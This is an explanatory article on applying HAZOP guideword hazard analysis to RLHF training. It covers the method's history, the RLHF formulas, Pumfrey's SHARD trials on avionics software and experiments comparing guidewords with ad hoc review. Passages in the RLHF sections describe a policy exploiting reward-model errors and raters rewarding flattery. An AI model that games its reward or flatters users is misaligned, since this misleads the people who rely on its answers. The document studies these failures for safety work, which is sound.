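# Guideword hazard analysis (HAZOP) applied to reinforcement learning from human feedback

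## How guideword analysis works and what the training pipeline consists of

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is a structured search for hazards in a design. A team takes the design one part at a time and applies short prompts called guidewords (NO, MORE, REVERSE, LATE and a few others) to what that part should do. When this reveals a believable departure from the intention, the team works out its possible causes and consequences. Chemical engineers developed the method in the 1960s, and it has since spread to oil platforms, railways, medical devices and software.

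Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using a reward learned from people's judgements of its answers. The training runs in stages, each with its own materials and ways of going wrong, so a chemical engineer would find the flow diagram fairly familiar. Developers do much of their search for problems at the end of this pipeline, by red-teaming, which means probing a model with inputs chosen to bring out bad behaviour. Red-teaming often follows no prescribed procedure, and it examines the model rather than the process that produced it. This raises the question of whether applying guidewords to the training pipeline could find hazards that probing the finished model misses.

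The relevant hazards are misalignment hazards, which are conditions in training that can lead a model to pursue or display behaviour its developers did not intend. An example would be an instruction sheet that leads raters to favour confident wrong answers. Red-teamers may see the sheet's effect if they try an input that reveals it, but they do not examine the sheet itself. A HAZOP team would examine it, but a paper analysis cannot show whether the trained model actually behaves badly.

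### The procedure

A HAZOP team has at least four members and rarely more than seven, according to BSI's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2001), the British printing of the first international guide to the method. A study leader from outside the design team runs the sessions, and a recorder writes down the results. The designer explains how the system would respond to a given fault, and a user explains what that response would mean in practice. Specialists join as needed.

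The team works from a drawing, which for a plant is normally the piping and instrumentation diagram. For programmable electronics, the guide suggests data flow diagrams, among others. The team divides the drawing into nodes, parts small enough for it to say what each one is for. A node's design intent is what it is supposed to do. IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), the current edition of the same guide, describes design intent as a desired or specified range of behaviour. Each node also has parameters, such as flow, temperature or composition. (Practitioners mostly say node and parameter, but the two editions use other terms, some of which differ between them.) In *Risk Assessment*, a set of teaching slides, Haugen and Rausand describe the central step as combining one guideword with one parameter to get one deviation, a possible departure from the design intent.

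Seven guidewords are basic, and four more deal with time and order.

| Guideword | Meaning | In a chemical plant |
|---|---|---|
| NO | Nothing the designer intended happens | The feed line carries nothing |
| MORE | Too much of a quantity | The reactor runs too hot |
| LESS | Too little of a quantity | The pump delivers too little |
| AS WELL AS | The intended thing happens, with something extra | Impurities travel with the feed |
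| PART OF | Only some of the intended thing happens | A blend arrives with an ingredient missing |
| REVERSE | The opposite happens | Liquid runs backwards through the line |
| OTHER THAN | Something else happens instead | The supply tank holds the wrong material |
| EARLY | Ahead of the clock | Cooling starts ahead of schedule |
| LATE | Behind the clock | Filtration starts behind schedule |
| BEFORE | Too soon in the sequence | Heating precedes mixing when it should follow |
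| AFTER | Too far on in the sequence | An additive goes in after the step that needed it |

BSI works through an example in which two pumps feed materials A and B into a reactor. There must always be more A than B, or the reactor may explode. The node is the line that carries A, and its intent is to transfer A continuously, faster than B arrives. When the team applies REVERSE to the flow, the deviation is that material runs from the reactor back into A's supply tank. A possible cause is that the reactor's pressure exceeds what the pump can deliver. The consequence is a contaminated tank. The worksheet records that the drawing shows no safeguards, which are measures that prevent a deviation, detect it or limit its effect. The action, assigned to a named team member, is to consider a non-return valve.

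An example in *HAZOP*, a guide from the UK Ministry of Defence's ASEMS Online, also leads to a non-return valve. A hose carries fuel from a tanker to a ship, and the fuel can siphon back when the crew disconnects the hose. The operator already closes a manual valve first, but the team still recommends adding a non-return valve. This fits the method, in which an existing safeguard is no reason to stop exploring a hazard. The added valve can also fail. Mocellin, De Tommaso and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental methods in chemical engineering*, list a defective check valve (another name for a non-return valve) among the typical causes of reverse flow.

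Analysts trace each deviation back to its causes and forward to its consequences. Failure mode and effects analysis, the method engineers most often compare with HAZOP, starts from a broken component and only works forward. The difference could matter for training, which can produce an unwelcome result without anything an engineer would call broken.

Many combinations of guideword and parameter make no sense. Crawley (2018), in *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*, recalls that study leaders in the 1980s tended to work through every combination anyway, until their teams objected if anyone skipped one. A team can record every combination or only those where it found a problem. The shorter record is easier to handle, but it leaves out what the team considered and dismissed. The full record is needed to check whether a HAZOP finds things that red-teaming misses.

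BSI's example interpretations of the guidewords have one column for process plants and another for programmable electronics, which lists REVERSE as "normally not relevant". That is probably fair for a signal on a wire. RLHF, however, maximises a signed number learned from labels that point one way or the other, and both the sign and the labels could be reversed. A team that copied the entry would therefore lose one of its more promising guidewords. Engineers rewrote the guidewords when they applied the method to software, and others did so again for machine learning.

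Training also resembles a batch process more than a continuous one, because its steps follow an order. For batch processes, HAZOP treats each instruction as a node. In the guide's example, a worker takes 12 kg of powder A to make a plastic component. Under OTHER THAN, the worker takes the wrong bag of powder, and the action is to consider a distinctive colour for each material's bags. Under LESS, the powder is weighed incorrectly. A dataset could replace the powder in this example. Crawley warns that practitioners used to analyse batch processes as if they were continuous and missed possible outcomes as a result.

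### Where the method came from, and its limits

The method began at Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), the British chemical company, whose new plants of the 1960s were large and sometimes very troublesome. ICI abandoned one of them, a vinyl acetate plant, within six months of start-up. SCI's *Safety first* (2016) describes the first study, in which three people met three days a week for four months to go through the design of a phenol plant. Haugen and Rausand date the start to 1963 and Crawley to 1964. According to ASEMS Online, ICI developed the method because it had examined the review techniques used around the company and concluded that their quality depended too much on who was in the team. One could make the same complaint about red-teaming.

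H. G. Lawley of ICI published the first account of HAZOP in the open literature in 1974. In the same year, an explosion at the Nypro plant in Flixborough killed 28 people. The first HAZOP course for outsiders followed shortly afterwards and was fully booked. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) issued its guide, IEC 61882, in 2001 and revised it in 2016. The first edition defined risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, where harm meant injury or damage to people, property or the environment. The revision defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which can cover a model that behaves in ways its developers did not want but injures nobody.

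Process engineers acknowledge the method's limits. BSI states that no study can guarantee to find every hazard, and that whatever is missing from the drawing goes unexamined. Pasman and Rogers, in *HAZOP*, add that the sessions are tiring, so they are usually limited to half a day at a time, and that they take experienced staff away from other work. Mocellin and colleagues think the formal structure gives practitioners a false sense that the analysis is comprehensive. Turner (2019), in *Risk Assessing the Risk Identification Process*, split studies of this type into 25 steps and listed the ways each could fail. Incorrect diagnosis appeared most often, though the list came from a desk exercise, not from observed failures. Kaszniak (2009), in *Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses*, drew on accident investigations by the US Chemical Safety Board and found that companies repeatedly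 misapplied hazard analyses, the wider family that includes HAZOP, and so left hazards undetected or unappreciated.

Crawley describes the collapse of a water tank on an offshore platform. Investigators could not explain the collapse until they ran a HAZOP on the drawings, when one guideword led a team member to a low point in the vent line where water could collect, seal the line and let a vacuum form. Crawley thinks a HAZOP would "probably not" have found the fault beforehand. Anyone who applies guidewords to training failures whose causes are already public also has the benefit of hindsight, and should give the result less weight as evidence that the method can predict failures.

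### The four stages of RLHF

Data collection comes first. Developers start with a language model already trained to predict text. They gather prompts from users or paid writers, usually along with some good answers written by people, and train the model to imitate those answers. The result is the starting policy, where "policy" means the model in training, seen as a rule for producing answers. The policy then writes two or more answers to each of many prompts.

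In preference labelling, a rater follows written instructions to compare two answers to a prompt and records which is better as a preference label. Raters disagree, and they can judge only what they can check in the time they have, so a label is imperfect evidence of an answer's quality.

Reward modelling turns the labels into a score. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a number, and they connect the numbers to the labels through a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons:

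P(a ≻ b | x) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, a and b are the two answers, and r(x, a) is the reward model's score for answer a. P(a ≻ b | x) is the probability that a rater prefers a to b. The function σ turns any difference z between two scores into a number from 0 to 1, and e is approximately 2.718. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73% and a three-point lead gives 95%.

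Training looks for the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. It does this by lowering a loss:

L(r) = −E[log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b))]

In this formula, a is always the answer the rater preferred, b is the one the rater rejected, E is the average over all the labels, and log is the natural logarithm. A label adds 0.31 to the sum being averaged if the reward model scores the preferred answer one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores the preferred answer one point lower.

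Both formulas depend only on the difference between two scores. Adding 100 points to the score of every answer to a prompt changes neither the probabilities nor the loss. A reward of 7 therefore has no meaning by itself, unlike a pressure of 7 bar in a pipe.

Fine-tuning, the last stage, trains the policy to write answers that the reward model scores highly, and charges it for moving away from where it began. The quantity to maximise is:

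J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · E[log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))]

The policy being trained is π, and y is an answer it writes to prompt x. π(y | x) is the probability that it writes that answer, and π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting policy would. E is now the average over prompts and the policy's own answers. The first term is the proxy reward, the measured score that training maximises in place of what people want. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they differ more. Developers multiply it by β, a positive number they choose, to get the KL penalty.

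How much β matters becomes clear from the exact solution. If training could reach the best possible policy, that policy would give each answer a probability proportional to

π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y) / β)

If two answers are equally likely under the starting policy and the reward model scores one of them a point higher, the optimal policy with β = 1 produces the higher-scoring answer 2.7 times as often as the other. With β = 0.1, the ratio is about 22,000. The ratio is the same whether the extra point reflects a better answer or a mistake in the reward model. Real training runs move toward this optimum but stop short of it.

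Developers now use other sources of reward alongside RLHF. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model compares the answers, often guided by written principles, and its choices replace some or all of the raters' labels. For mathematics and programming, developers can often do without a learned reward, because a program can check the final answer or run the code against tests. Developers may train one model with all three methods. A HAZOP would then have different nodes to examine, but a test suite, like a group of raters, has a design intent, and the guideword PART OF applies when the tests cover only some of the task.

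### Four assumptions

A team that applies HAZOP to a training pipeline makes four assumptions that are reasonable for a pump in a plant. It assumes that it knows the intent, that harm comes from deviating from that intent, that it can examine the parts one at a time, and that someone can state safe ranges.

The design intent matters most, because the team measures every deviation against it. BSI wants the intent to be as correct and complete as possible before the study starts, and places the work of verifying it outside the study. But developers use RLHF largely because nobody can write down what a good answer is. A team can still write and test a narrower intent, such as "the reward model ranks new pairs of answers as the raters would". It is much less clear whether several narrow intents together describe the behaviour the developers had in mind, and this may be the weakest point in applying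 HAZOP to RLHF.

Every row of the worksheet begins with a deviation, so the worksheet has no place for a hazard that involves none. Pasman and Rogers take up an argument by Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, that accidents can arise from faulty interactions between components that all work correctly. Her alternative, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), models a system as control loops and looks for unsafe control actions. Suppose that raters sincerely prefer answers that flatter them. The labels record this preference correctly, the reward model learns it and the policy maximises it. HAZOP can treat the preference as a deviation only if the intent already specified that raters should prefer accurate answers.

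Examining one node at a time keeps the work manageable, but, as ASEMS Online notes, HAZOP concentrates on single failures. A team can compensate by carrying the effects of each deviation forward into the next node, though BSI acknowledges that "in practice this is frequently not done". This matters for RLHF because its stages depend closely on each other. Raters judge the policy's answers, their labels shape the reward model, and the reward model reshapes the policy, which then produces kinds of answers that no rater has seen. The reward model can be accurate on the old answers and badly wrong on the new ones, even when neither node has a fault on its own.

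In the refuelling example, the safe ranges are printed on the equipment. The hoses can take 7 bar and the pump delivers at most 3, so the team knows what MORE pressure would mean and how far the system is from the hoses' limit. β and the number of fine-tuning steps have no such ratings, and the reward has no fixed zero from which to measure a limit. A team can still apply MORE to the number of steps, but someone has to run experiments to find out how many steps are too many, and the answer may change with the next reward model.

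## Trials on avionics software in the 1990s

Engineers tried to adapt HAZOP to computers long before anyone trained a language model on human preferences. ICI had a version for computers by the late 1980s, though it was really a checklist drawn from the company's incident records. In the early 1990s several authors proposed proper adaptations, one of which kept NO, MORE and LESS and added WRONG. In his doctoral thesis at the University of York, *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses*, Pumfrey (1999) reviews these proposals and describes his trials of his own version on industrial systems, including what went badly.

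By then, a draft British Ministry of Defence safety standard named HAZOP as a method the ministry could require contractors to use, but nobody had written suitable guidance on how to apply it to computers. The ministry set up a panel and later contracted Cambridge Consultants, a technology consultancy, to write the guidance, which became Defence Standard 00-58. Over the same years, mostly between 1994 and 1996, Pumfrey developed his own method, Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD), and commented on drafts of the standard. The two methods are similar but differ mainly in their guidewords, and SHARD does not require a full team at every stage.

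### From fluids to messages

Process engineers had refined their guidewords over some thirty years and trusted them for chemical plants, but Pumfrey was unsure whether the same words would work for software. A pipe can hold more or less liquid at any moment. Software passes separate messages, each of which arrives or fails to arrive, at a certain time and with certain contents, so it is hard to say what the guideword MORE would mean for a message.

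So he started from published research on how computers fail. He treated each transmission of information as a service that can fail in whether it happens, when it happens or what it contains, which gave six failure classes. He then worked out what each class would mean for different kinds of data flow in MASCOT, a family of notations for drawing software designs. The table shows three of the flows he covered.

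| Failure class | General meaning | Number read from a device | Number kept in a pool | Record sent through a channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Nothing arrives when something should | No read | No update | No data |
| Commission | Something arrives when nothing should | Unwanted read | Unwanted update | Extra data |
| Early | Ahead of time | Early | Not applicable | Early |
| Late | Behind time | Late | Old data | Late |
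| Subtle value error | Wrong, and the error cannot be detected | Wrong but within range | Wrong but within range | Incorrect |
| Coarse value error | Detectably wrong | Out of range | Out of range | Inconsistent |

A pool is a shared store that one process writes to and any number of others can read at any time. If the writer is late or stops, the readers continue with the data already there. A late write therefore leaves them with old data, and nothing in the system halts to reveal the problem. In a channel, the reader has to wait for the writer, so a late write causes a noticeable delay in everything downstream.

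Fine-tuning in RLHF uses its reward model more like a pool than a channel, because if nobody has updated the reward model, training continues with scores learned from older answers. The table also covers a reversed preference label, which counts as a subtle value error because the wrong answer is still one of the two permitted entries. But SHARD has no REVERSE guideword, so the team would have to think of a reversed label without a prompt.

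### Seven flows in two days

The largest team trial was on an avionics subsystem that British Aerospace had recently built and was still testing. The subsystem ran tests, managed configurations and collected maintenance data. It did not control or navigate the aircraft, but it could contribute to an accident indirectly, for example by selecting a test mode at the wrong moment. The company already had a complete hazard analysis of the subsystem from functional failure analysis, in which analysts consider what would happen if a system failed to provide each function, provided it when it was not wanted, or provided it incorrectly. The trial's results could therefore be compared with that analysis, in addition to testing the procedure.

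Pumfrey led a team of five. The recorder and the member who played the part of the user came from the group that had specified the system. The other two were a designer and a representative of the independent verification team. They met for five three-hour sessions. The team spent most of the first day on an introduction and a practice example, and the last session discussing the method. In between, they analysed seven data flows, roughly one an hour, three of which were so closely related that the team could have treated them as one.

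Even so, the team confirmed a hazard that was missing from the earlier analysis. This is probably the most encouraging result of the trial, although it was not due to the guidewords alone, because the hazard was already suspected. For the flows it covered, the team also found every safety-related failure in the earlier analysis and showed more clearly how one failure led to another. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because some of the staff had worked on both analyses and brought their conclusions from the first to the second.

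Several things slowed the team down. Only the designer and the verification representative could read the design notation fluently, so the others needed repeated explanations. The drawings mostly showed one process to a page, and the supporting descriptions were in very large printouts that someone had to search by hand. Designers had split some processes into several boxes to get around a limit in their drawing tool, and analysis of those parts produced almost nothing useful.

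Often nobody present could answer a question about the system. The team should have noted each such question and met again later, but so many questions came up that it made assumptions instead, some of which turned out to be inappropriate. The team also had no higher-level analysis to build on, so it kept following the effects of each failure outwards, sometimes as far as the training of ground crews.

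The makeup of the team also mattered. Some members knew the system so well that they struggled to look at it afresh, and they digressed into their own favourite ideas. A rather reserved designer faced what Pumfrey calls a "rather bullish user representative". Pumfrey, who had to keep order, was the youngest person there and an outsider.

Pumfrey's carefully refined guidewords also hindered the analysis. The team argued over a table like the one above, agreed on it, and then kept finding flows that it did not fit. After each revision, they went back over finished pages to see whether the new words suggested anything further. They could not agree whether an "undetectable" error was one that no mechanism could catch or one that the current design did not catch. Afterwards, they said they would have preferred to use only the six general classes, and they thought the traditional HAZOP words would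 have been less relevant and more work. Pumfrey concluded that guidewords matter most as a way to start discussion.

Pumfrey concluded that teams suit analysis at a fairly high level, where the members' different knowledge is useful. At lower levels, the work is mostly repetitive and confirms what people already know. One or two analysts can do it, calling an expert when they need one, and the team needs to meet again only if the detailed analysis contradicts its earlier work. McDermid, Nicholson and colleagues (1995), including Pumfrey, had already raised concerns about the traditional team approach after applying HAZOP and related techniques to four computer-based systems.

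An RLHF pipeline needs people who know the raters, the product and the training code to decide what the raters' instructions are meant to achieve, but not to check each field in a file of labels.

### Smaller groups

An earlier trial gave some evidence for the same conclusion. British Aerospace was fitting an existing gun control system into the command system of a new class of frigate and could not spare enough staff for a full study, so Pumfrey worked with two of its engineers. They examined whichever flows interested the engineers, in no particular order, and produced about seventy entries over some fifteen pages before project deadlines ended the trial. Most of the resulting actions were questions about a ten-year-old design whose reasoning nobody had written down. Pumfrey thought this unsystematic approach "surprisingly successful" and gave much of the credit to the engineers' interest.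 The seventy entries cannot be compared directly with the avionics team's seven flows, because one flow can produce many entries.

Pumfrey and one other researcher spent about 300 person-hours analysing 73 deviations across nine main flows in a computer-assisted braking system, or around four person-hours per deviation. A similar study of RLHF would take a long time at that rate, though the total includes a good deal of repeated work because the pair kept changing the design in response to what they found. At one stage they continued the analysis as though their proposed corrections were already in place, and the result matched no version of the design. Pumfrey then made it a rule to tie each analysis to one frozen version. A study of a training pipeline would need the same rule, which might be hard to follow if the developers change the data and settings from week to week.

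The two researchers also tried working alone on parts of the braking system. Each made less progress per hour than the pair did together, either running out of ideas or getting lost in detail. Reviewing each other's solo work then took almost as long as doing it together would have. Two people therefore seem to be much better than one, though this evidence comes from a single pair.

The two researchers learned to work backwards from the system's outputs. If a bad output can do no harm, analysts can pass quickly over everything that feeds only that output. Defence Standard 00-58 recommended starting from the inputs, which makes analysts follow every deviation through the whole system before they know whether it matters. In RLHF, working backwards would mean starting from the trained model's behaviour and asking what in the reward, then in the labels, then in the prompts could produce it. This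 would save less work than it did in avionics, because almost everything in the RLHF pipeline contributes to the same output.

Engineers at British Aerospace Dynamics ran the last major trial largely by themselves. Their system was an interlock to stop a frigate from firing two missiles at once from opposite ends of the ship, in case the missiles' paths crossed overhead. Pumfrey, who knew nothing about the system, led a team through two flows in a one-day opening meeting. The team soon identified the backup data link and the software that switched to it as areas of concern. The engineers were encouraged because the company's own analyses had already identified the same areas. Later they had more trouble, when they treated every deviation suggested by a guideword as a real danger. Pumfrey had to explain that a deviation needs attention only if someone can find a plausible cause for it. The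 engineers finished the study and recommended that their company adopt SHARD.

### The finished method

Pumfrey eventually cut the guidewords to five: omission, commission, early, late and value. Analysts now considered separately whether anyone could detect a deviation, since a missing or late message can be as hard to notice as a wrong number. He supplied further prompts for most of the words. Omission, for instance, can mean that one message is missing, that every third message is missing, or that all messages are missing from some point on. He found no general prompts for value, because wrong values depend so much on the application. This is awkward for RLHF, where many of the worrying errors are plausible but wrong labels and scores.

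SHARD also partly answers the earlier objection that a HAZOP worksheet has no row for harm without a deviation. Before applying any guideword, the analysts ask whether the intended operation is itself safe. Pumfrey warns that the specification may be faulty, so they should judge safety against the system's real purpose. A team studying RLHF could use this step to ask whether raters' sincere preferences are worth maximising. However, the step does not help them answer that question, and it is only one box in a flowchart that is otherwise mostly about deviations.

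Leveson (2026) writes in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that no attempt to extend traditional hazard analysis to software has succeeded in practice, because software typically causes losses while doing exactly what its developers intended. Pumfrey's trials do not fully support that conclusion, since engineers used his method, SHARD, and found it helpful. But the trials are also weak evidence of success, because when he submitted his thesis, at least two companies had provisionally recommended SHARD but nobody had yet applied it in earnest to a live project.

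In *Software Hazard and Safety Analysis*, McDermid (2002) describes functional failure analysis, the simpler relative of HAZOP that British Aerospace had used, as "judgemental and error prone". He reports an estimate that typical analyses find only 80% of hazards or their high-level causes, but does not explain where the figure comes from.

### Judging a method by past failures

Pumfrey acknowledged that it is hard to show that a method like his works. Accidents are too rare to use as a measure, and developing the same system twice to compare two methods would cost too much. Researchers could plant faults in a design and see who finds them, but small invented examples are unlikely to contain the subtle hazards found in real projects. If different analysts use the two methods, the better result may only reflect the better analysts, and if the same analysts use both, they carry ideas from one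 into the other. Researchers have nonetheless run controlled comparisons of HAZOP with unstructured review.

A cheaper way to test the method is to take a failure whose cause is known and ask whether the method would have caught it. One of the smaller SHARD trials came close to this. Chris Harper, formerly of British Aerospace Airbus, retrospectively analysed a partly completed design and found a problem that the project's developers had discovered only when they tested the equipment on a rig. The analysis cost less than 4% as much as the redevelopment that followed. Pumfrey thought that this one lucky find distorted the ratio, and that the method usually cost about as much as functional failure analysis. He does not say whether Harper already knew about the problem, and the find is much less impressive if he did.

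The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 because of a fault in its inertial reference software, which had been carried over from Ariane 4. Advocates of Design by Contract, a way of programming in which programmers state the conditions each piece of software relies on, argued that their method would probably have prevented the fault. Garlington's *Critique of "Put it in the contract"* (1997) found too little evidence for this claim. *The Ariane 5 Failure*, a web page that collects analyses of the accident, adds that an explicit inspection, among other measures, would have caught the problem before launch. The advocates therefore had to show that their method would have exposed such mistakes more reliably than the alternatives.

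HAZOP would also require analysts to find a plausible cause for the fault. The fault on Ariane 5 arose when the software tried to store a number too large for the space allotted to it, and SHARD's guideword "value" leads directly to that possibility. But if the analysts had taken the intended range from Ariane 4, whose trajectory kept the number small, they could reasonably have found no plausible cause and moved on. Someone who already knows how the flight ended will easily identify the cause.

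A test of this kind is more informative when the method fails it. If no guideword leads to the fault even when the analysts already know what it is, a team that did not know would have had little chance of finding it. A guideword that does lead to the fault shows only that the method could have identified it. The team would still have had to reach that row among hundreds, take it seriously and persuade someone to change the design. The test also does not count false alarms, because nobody goes back to count the plausible deviations that never caused an accident.

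## Two controlled experiments against ad hoc review

Jurkiewicz, Nawrocki and colleagues (2015), in *HAZOP-based identification of events in use cases*, avoided the problem of hindsight by giving the same document to people with and without guidewords and counting what each person found.

The document was a software specification made up of use cases. A use case describes, step by step, how someone uses software to reach a goal, such as applying to a university. It should also list events that could interrupt those steps, such as admissions having already closed. The researchers took a specification of 33 use cases and deleted every event, leaving 156 steps. Participants had to work out which events could occur at each step.

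The HAZOP-based method, called H4U (HAZOP for Use Cases), treats the usual steps as the design intent and each event as a deviation. It keeps all eleven guidewords and combines them with only three parameters: the data going in and out, the data already stored, and time. If a candidate is supposed to enter personal details, applying NO to the incoming data gives the event in which the candidate leaves those details out. Two experts derived the parameters from 50 events in industrial use cases. To check the parameters, experts then expressed another 300 events as combinations of these parameters and the guidewords.

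This is much less than a full HAZOP. Participants recorded only the deviations, without causes, consequences or safeguards. They also worked alone, whereas Pumfrey valued guidewords mainly for starting discussions.

### Students and professionals

The first experiment involved 18 fourth- and fifth-year software engineering students at Poznan University of Technology. The researchers randomly assigned nine to H4U and nine to ad hoc review, gave each group a 15-minute presentation, and then allowed 60 minutes for the task. The second experiment followed the same design with 82 professionals, who had an average of six years' experience. The researchers discarded the work of 18 professionals as incomplete, since some had left early for work and others had spent time writing out how the software should respond. That left 32 in each group.

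The researchers measured two things for each participant:

Speed = steps reviewed / 60 minutes

Accuracy = distinct events the participant found / distinct events that anyone found in the same steps

Suppose someone reviews 30 steps in 60 minutes and lists 10 of the 50 acceptable events that all the participants together found in those steps. Their speed is 0.5 steps a minute and their accuracy is 0.20.

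| | Students, ad hoc | Students, H4U | Professionals, ad hoc | Professionals, H4U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 9 | 9 | 32 | 32 |
| Mean accuracy | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Lowest and highest accuracy | 0.09–0.25 | 0.05–0.44 | 0.03–0.28 | 0.03–0.45 |
| Mean speed (steps a minute) | 2.23 | 0.64 | 1.77 | 1.04 |

Guidewords improved accuracy in both experiments, but even the best group found only about a quarter of the known events. Professionals improved by four percentage points, which is small next to the differences between individuals using the same method. Students did better than professionals, some of whom had never heard of use cases, perhaps because the students had studied them more recently.

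If guidewords made no difference to accuracy, chance would produce an advantage this large about 3.2% of the time among students and 2.5% among professionals. These p-values come from one-sided tests, which test only for an improvement. Two-sided tests would double them, and the students' result would then miss the usual 5% threshold. Ad hoc review was faster, with p-values of about 0.00004 for students and 0.00005 for professionals.

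Cohen's d measures how much the methods differed by dividing the difference between their average scores by the typical spread of individual scores. For accuracy it was 0.96 among students and 0.50 among professionals, conventionally a large and a medium effect. For speed it was 3.49 and 1.21. The statistical power for accuracy was 0.62 and 0.63, so even if the true effects were as large as the observed ones, experiments of this size would detect them less than two-thirds of the time. The two separate groups gave results in the same direction, which is probably more convincing than either p-value.

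### Speed against accuracy

Multiplying a participant's speed in steps per minute by their accuracy, and then by 60, gives a rough hourly yield in fully analysed steps. For example, someone who covers 60 steps and finds a quarter of the events in them has found roughly as many events as someone who covers 15 steps and finds them all. Jurkiewicz and colleagues published each participant's results, so the yield can be calculated for each person and then averaged. The average for students is about 23 with ad hoc review and 8 with H4U. For professionals, it is about 15 and 11.

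Ad hoc review does clearly better by this measure. The estimate assumes that events are spread evenly over the steps, that all events are equally worth finding, and that there are always new steps to review. The last assumption began to fail during the experiment. A reviewer who finishes all 156 steps in an hour has a speed of 2.6 steps per minute, and five of the nine students using ad hoc review recorded speeds at or very close to that. These five had reached the end of the document, with an average accuracy of 0.18.

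At their average speed with H4U, the students would need about four hours to cover the whole document. If their accuracy held up, they would find 26% of the events, compared with the 18% that the fastest ad hoc reviewers found in one hour. But the ad hoc reviewers would then have three more hours to go over the document again, and nobody tested how much they would find. Comparing the two methods over the same four hours would be more useful for RLHF. A training pipeline has only four main stages, so a reviewer will probably have time to cover them all, and the important measure is how much they miss at each stage.

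The guidewords may also have helped partly by slowing people down. Among professionals who covered fewer than 1.1 steps a minute, the 22 using H4U had an average accuracy of 0.22 and the seven using ad hoc review averaged 0.17. Among the faster professionals, both groups averaged 0.14. Seven slow ad hoc reviewers are too few to show how much of the difference between the slower groups came from the guidewords. Participants also chose their own pace, so the slower ones may have been more careful people.

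Practice might make H4U faster, since its users had learned it only minutes earlier. Most of the professionals who used it did not find it difficult, and about 53% wanted to use it in their next projects.

### What counted as an event

To calculate accuracy, the researchers needed a list of all the events that could occur. They considered using the events from the original specification or drawing up their own list, but instead pooled the events the participants found. The pooled list included every event from the original specification, which is somewhat reassuring. Still, an event nobody thought of could not lower anyone's score, so the true accuracy was probably lower than reported.

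Pooling also slightly favoured ad hoc review. Few H4U users reached the later steps, so fewer people contributed events there, and the ad hoc reviewers who reached those steps had a shorter list to match. The researchers thought this problem was more serious in the student experiment.

The events the researchers excluded are a greater problem for anyone interested in hazards. Participants proposed 4,024 events, of which the researchers rejected 1,593 as invalid or impossible for the software to detect. For example, if the software displays the wrong form, the user may notice but the software cannot respond. The remaining entries contained 2,510 events, because some listed several. The researchers then excluded another 960 as unsuitable for a use case, including 339 internal failures (such as a failure to save data), 68 timeouts and 57 connection problems.

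These exclusions are reasonable for use cases, which describe how software should respond to events it can detect, but they would be a poor way to choose hazards in RLHF. Training software cannot detect that a rater has accidentally reversed a preference label, so these rules would exclude that error. Of the 1,550 events that did count, 80% concerned missing, wrong or unavailable data, so the experiments are mostly evidence about how well people anticipate those problems.

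Accuracy also did not account for false alarms. Participants who proposed an event that the researchers later rejected lost only the time it took to write it down. In a real study, someone has to investigate each suggestion, so a method that produced many bad ones could create a lot of extra work even if its accuracy was high.

### Which guidewords people used

H4U users recorded which guideword helped them find each event. The table shows each guideword's share of the accepted events and of the two kinds of events the researchers left out.

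| Guideword | Accepted events (%) | Events the software could not detect (%) | Detectable but unsuitable for a use case (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NO | 47.5 | 38.5 | 44.4 |
| LESS | 12.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| BEFORE | 8.5 | 4.6 | 7.8 |
| PART OF | 7.7 | 10.7 | 3.4 |
| REVERSE | 6.0 | 3.8 | 11.0 |
| OTHER THAN | 5.8 | 10.7 | 5.3 |
| MORE | 5.2 | 10.0 | 4.2 |
| EARLY | 2.7 | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| AFTER | 2.0 | 1.8 | 9.1 |
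| LATE | 1.9 | 4.0 | 7.2 |
| AS WELL AS | 0.4 | 1.7 | 0.8 |

The guideword NO produced almost half of the accepted events, which is unsurprising because so many of them involved missing data. It also came first in the participants' list, which may have increased its share. MORE, LESS, REVERSE, OTHER THAN and LATE, which look more useful for RLHF, together produced 31%.

Several of these words had larger shares of the events that the researchers left out than of the events they accepted. MORE and OTHER THAN had almost twice as large a share of the undetectable events as of the accepted ones. REVERSE and LATE had larger shares of the events that were detectable but unsuitable for a use case. A low figure in the first column is therefore weak evidence that a guideword would be useless for finding hazards.

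Jurkiewicz and colleagues suggest merging some guidewords to save time, since participants used MORE and AS WELL AS interchangeably and found similar events with EARLY and BEFORE. They also warn that guideword usage may differ in other fields. The percentages may not show which guidewords prompted events, because a participant could think of an event first and then choose a guideword to fit it. The table also does not show whether any guideword led to events that ad hoc reviewers missed. Higher average accuracy could mean that H4U users found different kinds of events or only more of the obvious ones.

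A later tool by two of the same researchers suggests that many of the events were fairly routine. *Automated events identification in use cases* (Jurkiewicz and Nawrocki, 2015) describes rules that predict events from who performs a step, what kind of activity it is and what information it involves. The tool was about 80% accurate and processed 11 steps a minute, about four times as fast as ad hoc review and 20 times as fast as the HAZOP-based method. Where past projects make the possible problems this predictable, a good set of rules may be better than either kind of human review. RLHF developers would first need a comparable record of past problems.

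Language models can fill in HAZOP worksheets without such rules, but they did so poorly in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026). Four models, including GPT-4o and a version of Gemini, each produced worksheets from the same drawing of a process plant. The worksheets scored above 86% for similarity to one that experts had prepared, but only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid. Newer models might do much better, since these four are well behind the best ones available at the end of 2026. The gap between similarity and validity is still a good reason to check a worksheet's claims, even when it looks professional.

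### Comparisons between other methods

Most other experiments on software hazards have compared one structured method with another. In one, 42 third-year software engineering students looked for possible failures in a use case from a commercial system for electronic patient journals. Some used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), and others used misuse cases, which describe unwanted ways of using a system. On average, the misuse-case group found more failures involving users, and they also rated their method easier.

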